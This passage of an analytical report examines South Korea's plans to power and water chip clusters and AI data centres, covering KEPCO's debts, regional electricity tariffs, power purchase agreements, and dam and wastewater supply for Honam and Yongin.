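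KEPCO borrowed to cover its losses, and its total liabilities reached 210.7 trillion won at the end of June 2026. Interest costs about 11.5 billion won a day, or 4.2 trillion won a year, which is 7.6 won for every kilowatt-hour it sold in 2025. KEPCO has kept the fuel-cost adjustment at its 5 won maximum for 17 quarters in a row, so customers are in effect still paying for some of the fuel they used in 2022. The Korea Herald reported in *KEPCO to keep electricity rates frozen for Q3 amid financial troubles* (2026) that KEPCO kept the maximum again for the third quarter of 2026 despite factors pointing to a cut.

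KEPCO also asked Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to prepay roughly five years of electricity bills, 20 trillion won and 5 trillion won respectively. The money would have covered a quarter of the approximately 100 trillion won KEPCO needs for the grid. Both companies refused because they could not be sure the chip boom would last that long, according to *Samsung, SK hynix reject Kepco's W25tr power-bill proposal* (Jie, 2026). KEPCO can currently issue bonds worth up to five times its capital and reserves, but that temporary limit expires at the end of 2027. KEPCO will then need higher prices, public money or an extension of the limit, a few months before the 2028 general election.

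### Cheaper electricity away from Seoul

The regional rates that the ministry and KEPCO presented on 26 August would add a new item to industrial bills. The design excludes Jeju and divides the mainland into four zones by congestion and power flows. It then adjusts the rates within those zones to favour places that need investment, which produces 11 pricing areas.

The table applies the largest proposed cuts to a factory with a peak demand of 100 MW and a load factor of 80%. It assumes the factory pays the national average before the cut.

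| Zone | Largest cut per kWh | Rate after the cut | Yearly bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Southern capital region, including Yongin | About zero | 181.9 won | 127 billion won |
| Northern capital region, including Incheon | 10 won | 171.9 won | 120 billion won |
| Central region | 15 won | 166.9 won | 117 billion won |
| South, including Honam | 18 won | 163.9 won | 115 billion won |

The factory would save nearly 13 billion won a year in Honam. One of the planned Honam fabs, which would need nearly 1.6 GW, would save about 200 billion won a year. But each fab costs around 200 trillion won, so the yearly saving is only 0.1% of the investment. A few months' delay or a shortage of engineers could easily cost more.

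The cut matters more to steelmakers and petrochemical companies because energy makes up a larger share of their costs. Kim Sung-whan said at the hearing that they had often asked for lower rates because they struggled to compete abroad (NewsTomato, *Industrial Electricity Rates to Fall by up to 10%*, 2026). Lee Yun-gu also names these industries as the winners in *Steel and Petrochemicals Smile, Yongin Chips Cry* (2026). Many of their plants are already in the south and would get the discount without moving, so the reform works better as aid to existing industry than as a reason to relocate.

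Lee Yun-gu reported that 21 business groups welcomed the plan, which is unsurprising because almost no company would pay more for electricity. Yongin's chip plants would be worse off only relative to factories elsewhere. They also would not pay the full cost of the long power lines they need, which weakens the incentive to build near power stations.

KEPCO expects the lower rates to save industry about 2.8 trillion won a year, equal to two-thirds of KEPCO's interest bill. Seoul Shinmun's *Industrial Rates in Yeongnam and Honam to Fall by up to 10%* (2026) reports concern about KEPCO's finances and about conflict between regions. To limit KEPCO's loss, the government plans public funding and regional wholesale prices, which would pay generators less where power is plentiful. KEPCO could then buy power from Honam more cheaply, but solar farms without fixed-price contracts would earn less. The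 Hanbit reactors would also earn less, and because they belong to a KEPCO subsidiary, part of KEPCO's gain would come out of its own group's profits.

The government aims to introduce the regional rates by the end of 2026. It first has to settle the regional boundaries and amend both a ministry notice and KEPCO's supply terms.

### Separate rates for data centres and for different hours

The regional discount covers only industrial users, so data centres on the general rate would not receive it. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 75% would pay about 1.14 trillion won a year in either Honam or Yongin. The government promised a separate rate for data centres in June and confirmed on 4 August that it would introduce one this year. By 29 September it had published no discount, size threshold, contract length or hearing date, according to Seo Hyo-bin, who cites the opposition lawmaker Cho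 Kyung-tae.

Cho argues that foreign technology companies can't choose South Korea without knowing the price of electricity. The complaint is reasonable, since electricity makes up 40 to 60% of a data centre's operating costs, according to DigitalToday. A change of one won per kilowatt-hour would change the annual electricity bill of the data centre in the example by 6.6 billion won. Cho wants a competitive rate, but if all 18.4 GW opened, a discount of 10 won per kilowatt-hour would reduce KEPCO's revenue by 1.2 trillion won a year.

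Democratic Party lawmaker Eo Gi-gu wants to change the base charge as well. Data centres install servers and find customers gradually, so Eo proposes basing the charge in their early years on their lower peak demand at that stage, the *Electronic Times* reported in October. This would help genuine projects get started, but unless developers had to commit to a timetable, it would also make it cheaper to reserve grid capacity and leave it unused.

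Changes to industrial time-of-day electricity rates took effect in April. In February, the ministry planned to lower daytime prices and raise evening ones during the first quarter, Argus reported. According to a March headline on the news site ZDNet Korea, the average cut is 15.4 won per kilowatt-hour and 97% of companies would benefit. The cut probably applies only to the most expensive daytime rates, since applying it to all industrial consumption would cost KEPCO about 4 trillion won a year.

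The new rates reward users who can move work to midday or charge a battery then.

### How a data centre can buy clean power

South Korean law has allowed direct power purchase agreements (PPAs) for renewables since 2022. The buyer signs a long-term contract with a solar or wind farm, and the electricity travels over KEPCO's grid. The buyer also pays for use of the grid, energy lost on the way and the services that keep supply stable. If the farm can't meet all of the buyer's demand, KEPCO supplies the rest.

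Solar contracts cost about 150 won per kilowatt-hour. Assuming, for illustration, that extra charges add 25 won, the total is 175 won. That is slightly less than a factory near Seoul pays KEPCO and about the same as a data centre pays. In Honam, however, it would be 11 won more than the new industrial rate, so the regional discount could discourage factories from signing solar contracts in the region with the most solar power. If contract prices fall below 100 won by 2030, as the government hopes, solar contracts would be cheaper than KEPCO power in every zone.

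KEPCO's green tariff, the "green premium", is simpler. Customers bid to pay a surcharge on their normal bills and receive proof that they have paid for renewable electricity. The auctions began in 2021 with a minimum of 10 won per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 1 GW data centre could cover its whole consumption for 66 billion won a year, which would add 6% to its bill. The data centre could also buy renewable certificates separately from its electricity. Both purchases can count towards an annual RE100 target, but they don't guarantee that anyone builds a new plant.

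A data centre generally can't sign a direct power purchase agreement (PPA) with a nuclear or gas plant. As a limited exception, some local generators can sell directly to users in special zones under the law on distributed energy. On 27 July, Ko Dong-jin, an opposition lawmaker and former chief executive of Samsung Electronics, submitted a bill to let reactor operators supply chip and AI companies (Shin Jeong-in, 2026, *Ko Dong-jin Proposes Nuclear PPAs*).

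Nuclear PPAs would give companies steady carbon-free power at a predictable price. But if the power came from existing reactors, KEPCO would lose some of its cheapest supply. If replacing the 6.6 TWh a year used by a single 1 GW data centre cost 50 won more per kilowatt-hour, KEPCO's other customers would have to cover about 330 billion won a year. Limiting the contracts to new reactors would avoid most of this problem, but those reactors would be finished too late for the first data centres.

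### The data-centre law

The National Assembly passed a special act on AI data centres on 7 May, and it takes effect on 10 March 2027. Once it does, developers can apply for their permits through the science ministry. A permit will count as granted if the agency responsible doesn't refuse it in time. According to Shin & Kim, the limit is 150 days for a grid impact assessment and 90 days for consultation on energy use.

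Lawmakers also considered allowing direct gas PPAs for data centres outside the capital region. Asia Business Daily reports in *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly* that the PPA clause was limited to renewables after discussions with the climate ministry. According to Shin & Kim, a parliamentary committee feared that tying gas plants to particular users would make the national grid harder to run. Forty-one civic groups had also opposed the gas provision on climate grounds. The renewables-only clause adds little for buyers, who could already sign direct PPAs with renewable generators.

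Outside the capital region, a draft decree limits the act's exemption from the grid assessment to data centres with up to 50 MW of contracted power, according to *Grid Assessment Waived for AI Data Centres up to 50 MW* (Park Su-hyeong, 2026). The gigawatt-scale sites in the mega-projects would therefore still need the assessment. Near Seoul, the ministry plans to raise the pass mark for data centres from 70 to 75 points. Lee Jun-hee reports that the industry considers it unfair to single out data centres.

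To protect residents, Chae Hyun-il and nine colleagues in the Democratic Party proposed that large data centres should also need a permit from the local government, after a public consultation. The bill followed complaints in Yeongdeungpo, a Seoul district with four data centres and nine more on the way, according to *Bill Would Require Local Permits for AI Data Centres* (Choi Hyo-gyeong, 2026). Companies fear the permit would cause another delay. A clear size threshold and a deadline for decisions would meet much of that objection, but the bill leaves the threshold to a decree.

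The government has yet to settle technical rules for how data centres respond to grid faults. When grid voltage drops, backup equipment can protect servers by switching them to batteries, but a gigawatt of demand may then disappear at once, which can destabilise the grid. At a National Assembly forum on 4 December, Jeong Jae-jeong of Kyungpook National University said many sites could meet a new standard by changing software, as Hong Ji-hu (2026) reported in *Raise AI Data Centre Tax Credits to Chip Level*. Officials agreed a standard was needed but worried about burdening investors.

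### An independent regulator

The minister who approves electricity prices also promises cheap power to industry and is responsible for KEPCO's finances. A regulator outside the ministry could make these conflicts easier to see. The government promised one in August but did not say when it would be set up.

The Electricity Commission, which Kim Sung-whan has suggested making independent, already reviews rates, licences, market rules and disputes. To be independent in practice, it would need the power to make final decisions on at least some of these, fixed terms for its members, and its own staff and budget. The Assembly would have to amend the Electric Utility Act, which gives the minister the final decisions. If the finance ministry could still block rate increases to hold down inflation, the commission would have little control over the problem that created KEPCO's debts.

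A drawback of an independent regulator is that voters cannot remove the officials who approve price rises. Recovering all of KEPCO's costs in 2022 would have required a rise of more than 50%. But the government could have supported households from the state budget, where the Assembly would have debated the cost, instead of leaving KEPCO to borrow. The same approach would suit the regional rates. The regulator could approve differences that reflect transmission costs, and the government could pay for the part that promotes regional development.

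### Who pays if the data centres don't come

KEPCO recovers the cost of shared lines from all its customers over several decades. If an expected data centre never opens, the same cost is spread over fewer kilowatt-hours. If KEPCO spent 100 trillion won on the grid and repaid it over 40 years at 4% interest, it would pay about 5 trillion won a year, or 9.2 won per kilowatt-hour at its 2025 sales. Adding the 260 TWh a year that Park Wooyoung expects data centres and chip clusters to use would lower this to 6.2 won.

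If none of that demand appeared, a household using 300 kWh a month would pay about 11,000 won more a year. That figure overstates the risk from the lines, since some of the demand will appear and KEPCO would not build every line without it. But unused power stations would add to the bill, because KEPCO also has to honour long-term contracts and pay plants to stand by.

Developers could bear more of this risk. In Ohio, the utility AEP requires new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. A similar contract in South Korea could allow lower charges in the early years, as Eo wants, and still protect other customers. The missing deadline for starting work is a simpler problem, but the Assembly may have to amend the special act to fix it. A person involved in drafting the decree told Choi Ho that the act gives the government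 no mandate to set a deadline.

Samsung and SK hynix were unwilling to commit to five years of payments, even though KEPCO has to build them lines that will last for decades. Their refusal is understandable, since KEPCO wanted the cash in advance. They would have less reason to object to a minimum-payment contract, which would cost them extra only if they used less power than they had reserved.

Data-centre companies want more public support too. They get a 15% tax credit if they use the facility themselves, but about 1% if they lease it out, as SK and GS may do. Lee Young-tak of SK Telecom told the December forum that a 1 GW data centre would pay 800 billion won a year in corporate tax. A 15% credit on the full 65 trillion won cost of such a site would equal about 12 years of those payments. The actual credit would be smaller, partly because tenants often own the servers.

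Regions with power stations want cheaper electricity in return for hosting them, and KEPCO wants prices closer to its costs. Households get no regional discount because the ministry reasons that, unlike companies, they won't move for cheaper power. They could still pay for others' discounts.

Discounted electricity for the new demand may cost KEPCO's existing customers more than unused lines would. ZDNet Korea reported on 28 November that GS had broken ground on its data centre at Donghae in Gangwon, so at least some of the new demand is coming. If all 18.4 GW opened and received the same 18 won discount as factories in the south, KEPCO would give up 2.2 trillion won a year. Recovering that from existing customers would take about 4 won per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3 won in the example where none of the new demand appeared.

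## Water for chip plants and data centres

The August briefing covered water as well as electricity because fabs and data centres need both. Jung reports that Kim Sung-whan called stable supplies of both essential to the AI revolution and said the water measures would also help the country withstand droughts and floods. The two supplies also affect each other, since pumps and treatment plants use electricity and a data centre can save water by using more power.

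### How fabs and data centres use water

Chip makers rinse a wafer many times during production to remove chemicals and particles. Tap water contains salts and organic matter that would leave a residue, so chip plants purify it into ultrapure water, which contains almost nothing except water molecules. Filters remove particles, membranes hold back most salts, ultraviolet light breaks down organic molecules, and resins capture the remaining ions. The plants also use water of lower purity for cooling and for washing exhaust gases.

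Most of the water leaves the plant again. Samsung's South Korean sites took in 158.2 million tons in 2025, discharged 127.1 million and consumed 31.0 million, or about 20%. They also reused 108.7 million tons. (A ton of water is one cubic metre.)

Data centres need water mainly for cooling. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and evaporating a ton of water removes about 675 kWh of that heat. Cooling towers work this way and need little electricity. A closed loop circulates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor radiators or chillers. It loses hardly any water, but its fans and compressors use more power, especially in summer.

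If a 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 75% removed all its heat by evaporation, it would lose about 27,000 tons of water a day. At the same rate, all 18.4 GW of planned data centres would lose about 490,000 tons a day. *For Samsung and SK, the Next Task Is 2.15 Million Tons of Water* (Kwon Seo-a, 2026) reports that the Honam and Yongin chip clusters would take in 2.15 million tons a day. If the clusters consumed the same share of their intake as Samsung does, they would consume about 420,000 tons and return the rest. Data centres could therefore consume as much water as the chip clusters while taking in far less.

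Closed loops would avoid most of this loss, but they could use more electricity. If they raised a data centre's electricity use by 5%, they would use about 34 extra kWh for each ton of water saved, while desalinating a ton of seawater typically takes 3 to 4 kWh. Evaporating desalinated water could therefore use less electricity overall at coastal sites such as Ulsan and Donghae. Inland sites in regions short of water have a stronger reason to choose closed loops.

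### The 650,000 tons a day for Honam

The government has promised the four Honam fabs and their suppliers 650,000 tons of water a day, or about 237 million tons a year. Bae Young-dae of K-water, the state water company, told a National Assembly forum on 31 August that Gwangju uses just under 500,000 tons a day.

The government estimates that each fab will need 150,000 to 200,000 tons of water a day (Nam 2026, *Drought risk missing in water supply plan for new chip cluster*). Four fabs would need 600,000 to 800,000 tons, so the promised supply covers only the lower part of that range. Kwon notes that Gwangju has mentioned expanding to nine fabs, although the companies haven't confirmed this. Nine would need at least 1.35 million tons.

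The water would come from dams in the basins of the Yeongsan River, which flows past Gwangju, and the Seomjin River to the east, and from Jangheung Dam near the south coast. Lee Su-jeong (2026) reports in *Honam Chip Investment Depends on 650,000 Tons of Water a Day* that Kim Sung-whan said seven dams in the region can store about 1.5 billion tons and supply 3.37 million tons a day for homes, industry, farms and rivers. The cluster would need nearly a fifth of that daily supply.

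*Government Details Water Supply for Honam Chip Complex* (Kim Eun-jae, 2026) describes the ministry's plan of 30 June. The table combines that plan with details from Nam and from Hwang Won-hee.

| Source | Tons a day | What has to happen first |
|---|---:|---|
| Dongbok Dam, existing spare water | 50,000 | Pipeline |
| Dongbok Dam, additional storage | 250,000 | Larger dam and pipeline |
| Juam Dam, existing spare water | 50,000 | Pipeline |
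| Jangheung Dam, existing spare water | 100,000 | Pipeline |
| Boseong River Dam | 100,000 | Switch from hydropower to industrial use |
| Naju Dam | 100,000 | Replacement supply for farms |
| Total | 650,000 | |

Existing dams have only 200,000 tons of spare water a day. If the pipeline is ready, that would be enough for the first fab, which is due to start mass production in June 2030. The other fabs depend on larger changes.

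The largest change has already raised safety concerns. On 25 August, the State Council exempted the water project from a preliminary feasibility study (Hwang Tae-jong, *Gwangju Metropolitan City Welcomes Approval of Exemption from Feasibility Study*, 2026). Edaily reports that the exemption covered both the pipeline and the plan to raise Dongbok Dam. Six weeks later, the ministry was considering a new concrete dam 400 to 500 metres downstream instead, because of the safety concerns. This would add 300 billion won, bringing the cost to more than 800 billion (Seoul Shinmun, *Extra 300 Billion Won for Dongbok Dam Safety*, 2026). A feasibility study would have delayed the project, but it might have found the problem before the government committed to it.

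The date is now doubtful too. The Asia Business Daily reports that a new dam usually takes one or two years to fill after completion. Dongbok already has a reservoir, so filling the additional space might take less time. Builders would still have to finish well before mid-2030 for the new storage to help the first fabs.

Local people also want better flood protection. Dongbok overflowed in July 2025, and a provincial councillor criticised Gwangju for calling floodgates unnecessary despite 4.6 billion won of flood damage in 2020 (The Asia Business Daily's *Dongbok Dam Floodgate Installation Debate Reignites*). Gates would let operators lower the water before a storm, but keeping space empty for floods leaves less water stored for a drought.

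### What happens in a drought

A dam's average supply is a poor guide to what it can deliver in a dry year. For example, a reservoir that starts with 90 million tons and receives no new water can supply 300,000 tons a day for 300 days, but 600,000 tons a day for only 150. Enlarging a dam helps if enough rain falls beforehand to fill it.

Gwangju and South Jeolla came close to restricting residents' water use during the drought of 2022 and 2023. By March 2023, part of the Dongbok reservoir's bed was dry. The ministry expects the reservoir, once enlarged, to provide 46% of the chip cluster's water.

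Official forecasts show that the Yeongsan and Seomjin basins have little water to spare. Nam cites the national water plan for 2021 to 2030, which projects that the two basins would be short 78.4 million tons a year in a once-in-50-years drought. The Han River basin, more than twice as large, would have a similar shortage of 82.9 million tons. News1 reports a 2023 forecast that a repeat of the worst past drought could leave the Yeongsan and Seomjin basins short by up to 368,000 tons a day.

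Adding the cluster would raise that shortage to about 1.02 million tons a day. The ministry says it could free about 1.06 million, including 410,000 for emergencies, which is only 4% more than the shortage. In 2023 the government also planned 610,000 tons a day of new supply, but this would widen the margin only if it came from sources not already counted in the 1.06 million. In September the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, questioned whether the dams could supply the cluster reliably, Segye Ilbo reported.

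Kim Sung-whan told News1 that the drought was temporary and that Honam was not traditionally prone to drought, noting that the whole country was dry in 2023 and that Gangneung, on the east coast, had a drought in 2025. Kim said better use of the two rivers, treated wastewater and a higher Dongbok Dam would provide enough water. The comparison with other regions is fair, but fabs run for decades and will probably face another severe drought, and even a temporary shortage can stop production.

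The Korean Federation for Environmental Movement, a campaign group, argues that finding water and deciding who gets it are separate questions. It criticised the ministry for not explaining how it would allocate water in a drought or consult residents and farmers. An industry official told Nam that factories cannot come before people's drinking water.

The ministry's response to a drought in August 2026 hints at its priorities. Two days before the briefing, Lee Jun-hee reported that Pyeongnim Dam in the Yeongsan basin had reached the "caution" level. The ministry used other sources to protect household and industrial supplies, and cut water for farms and rivers. If it did the same in a longer drought, farmers would lose water before the fabs did, so farmers have good reason to ask for written rules and compensation before the fabs open.

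### The farmers and the two rivers

This problem arises at Naju Dam even in normal years. The dam is one of four reservoirs that together irrigate about 30,000 hectares of farmland, according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry wants to supply farms downstream with water from the Yeongsan, which is closer to them than the dam. It estimates that this would save 210,000 tons of dam water a day, and 100,000 tons of that would go to the cluster.

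Hwang Won-hee reports that the ministry promised farmers new pumping stations and pipes, repairs to old irrigation equipment, and consultation. The exchange could work well if the new pumps are ready before the dam's water goes to industry. If the pumps fail during the rice-growing season, farmers would bear the loss. Letting farmers keep the right to draw on Naju Dam in an emergency would protect them, but the fabs would need another source just when water was scarce.

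The Research Service also warned of conflict between the Seomjin and Yeongsan river basins. The Dongbok, Juam and Boseong River dams, which would supply 450,000 of the 650,000 tons a day, are in the Seomjin basin, but the planned fab site is in the Yeongsan basin. If the fabs returned 80% of their water, as Samsung's existing sites do, they would discharge about 520,000 tons a day, probably into the Yeongsan. That river could therefore gain water while the Seomjin lost it. Communities on the Seomjin could reasonably ask for minimum flows that the cluster's operators must respect.

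### Reuse, underground dams and desalination

Treated wastewater is the most promising alternative to more dam water, because a city keeps producing it in a drought. K-water's president, Yoon Seok-dae, said at the June briefing that Gwangju treats about 600,000 tons of sewage a day, Lee Su-jeong reports. The government is considering taking 300,000 tons a day from the city's largest plant, in addition to the 650,000 from dams, according to Kwon. That water could replace all the extra supply from a larger Dongbok Dam.

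SK hynix already uses treated wastewater at its Cheongju site in central South Korea. A plant there produces 35,000 tons of industrial water a day and sends 29,400 tons to the company. The Gwangju project would be more than eight times as large. Wastewater also contains more organic matter than dam water, including urea, which passes easily through many membranes. Kim Sung-jun of Konkuk University told the August forum that Samsung and SK hynix should help with the additional treatment. This is reasonable, since they will benefit from the water and know how pure it needs to be.

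Gwangju's treated wastewater normally flows into the Yeongsan, so reusing 300,000 tons of it a day would leave less water for farms downstream, including those that are supposed to give up water from Naju Dam. The fabs could replace most or all of the water taken from the river by discharging their own treated wastewater upstream of the farms' pumps. The location and quality of the discharge therefore matter to farmers as much as the volume.

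An underground dam is a watertight wall built across a layer of sand or gravel. It holds back groundwater that would otherwise flow away, and wells bring the water to the surface. The water doesn't evaporate, and people can keep using the land above. However, these dams store too little water for a large chip cluster. A layer 1 km long, 200 metres wide and 10 metres deep, with a fifth of its volume available for water, would hold 400,000 tons, which the Honam cluster would use in 15 hours. Such dams are better suited to islands and small coastal towns.

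Mobile desalination plants, in containers or on ships, can go wherever a drought is worst. They force seawater through membranes at high pressure, which takes a lot of electricity. They suit small communities better than fabs, because supplying the cluster would take 650 plants producing 1,000 tons a day each. A permanent plant on the coast could produce far more, but would need a pipeline to Gwangju, which is inland.

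Electricity use would not rule out any of these sources. The table compares the electricity needed to supply all 650,000 tons a day with typical equipment to the 44 TWh a year that the fabs would use.

| Illustration | Electricity per ton | Electricity a year | Share of the fabs' use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pumping dam water 100 metres uphill | 0.35 kWh | 0.08 TWh | 0.2% |
| Purifying treated wastewater | 1 kWh | 0.24 TWh | 0.5% |
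| Desalinating seawater | 3.5 kWh | 0.83 TWh | 1.9% |

Even desalination would add less than 2% to the cluster's electricity demand. Construction costs, pipelines and the disposal of salty waste are more serious obstacles.

### Yongin and the case for using existing dams better

Yongin needs 1.5 million tons of water a day, even more than Honam. An integrated supply project would provide 1.07 million tons from the Soyanggang, Chungju and Hwacheon dams and from treated wastewater. Hwang Won-hee reports that the government has brought the first 310,000 tons forward from January 2031 to May 2029. The other 760,000 tons are due from July 2034. The first 310,000 tons would supply one or two fabs, based on the government's estimate of how much water each fab needs.

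The pipeline has also met local opposition. Park Gwanyeol, mayor-elect of Gwangju in Gyeonggi Province (not the Gwangju in Honam), began a solo protest outside Samsung, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Mayor-Elect Park Gwanyeol Stages Solo Protest in Front of Samsung*. He objected that the project demanded sacrifices only from his city.

On 27 August the ministry decided to proceed with five of the 14 dams the previous government proposed. *Mega-Project Water Demand Revives Five Dams* (Kim Eun-jae, 2026) links the decision to the mega-projects and puts the additional supply at 260,000 tons a day. But according to *Korea scales back Yoon-era dam plan, moves ahead with 5 projects* (Jung Min-ho, 2026), all five are meant for flood control, and only two, Jicheon and Amicheon, would also supply water. Neither is in Honam. The five dams would cost about 1.67 trillion won and still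 need feasibility and environmental reviews.

Environmental groups in Gwangju, a city in Honam, opposed the 14 dams in March 2025. They said the official forecast exaggerated shortages because it left out declines in population and farm demand (The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Environmental Groups Urge Withdrawal of Climate Response Dam*). If they are right, existing dams can spare more water for industry than the forecast implies.

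A November study by the Korea Environment Institute, a government-funded research body, gives some support to this view. Kim Han-gyeol of the environmental news site Ecomedia reports that users' contracts for dam water exceed their actual use by an average of 1.058 billion tons a year, or about 2.9 million tons a day. That is more than the Honam and Yongin clusters need together. The institute recommends changing contracts and charges to free some of this unused water before developing new sources.

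Fabs can't use all of that water, because some of it is in the wrong basin and cities may need their unused allowance in a dry year. But the ministry could ask users to release what they don't need, as it did with unused grid capacity, and pay some of them to keep the rest available for emergencies. This would probably be faster than building a dam, and would show how much new storage the clusters need.
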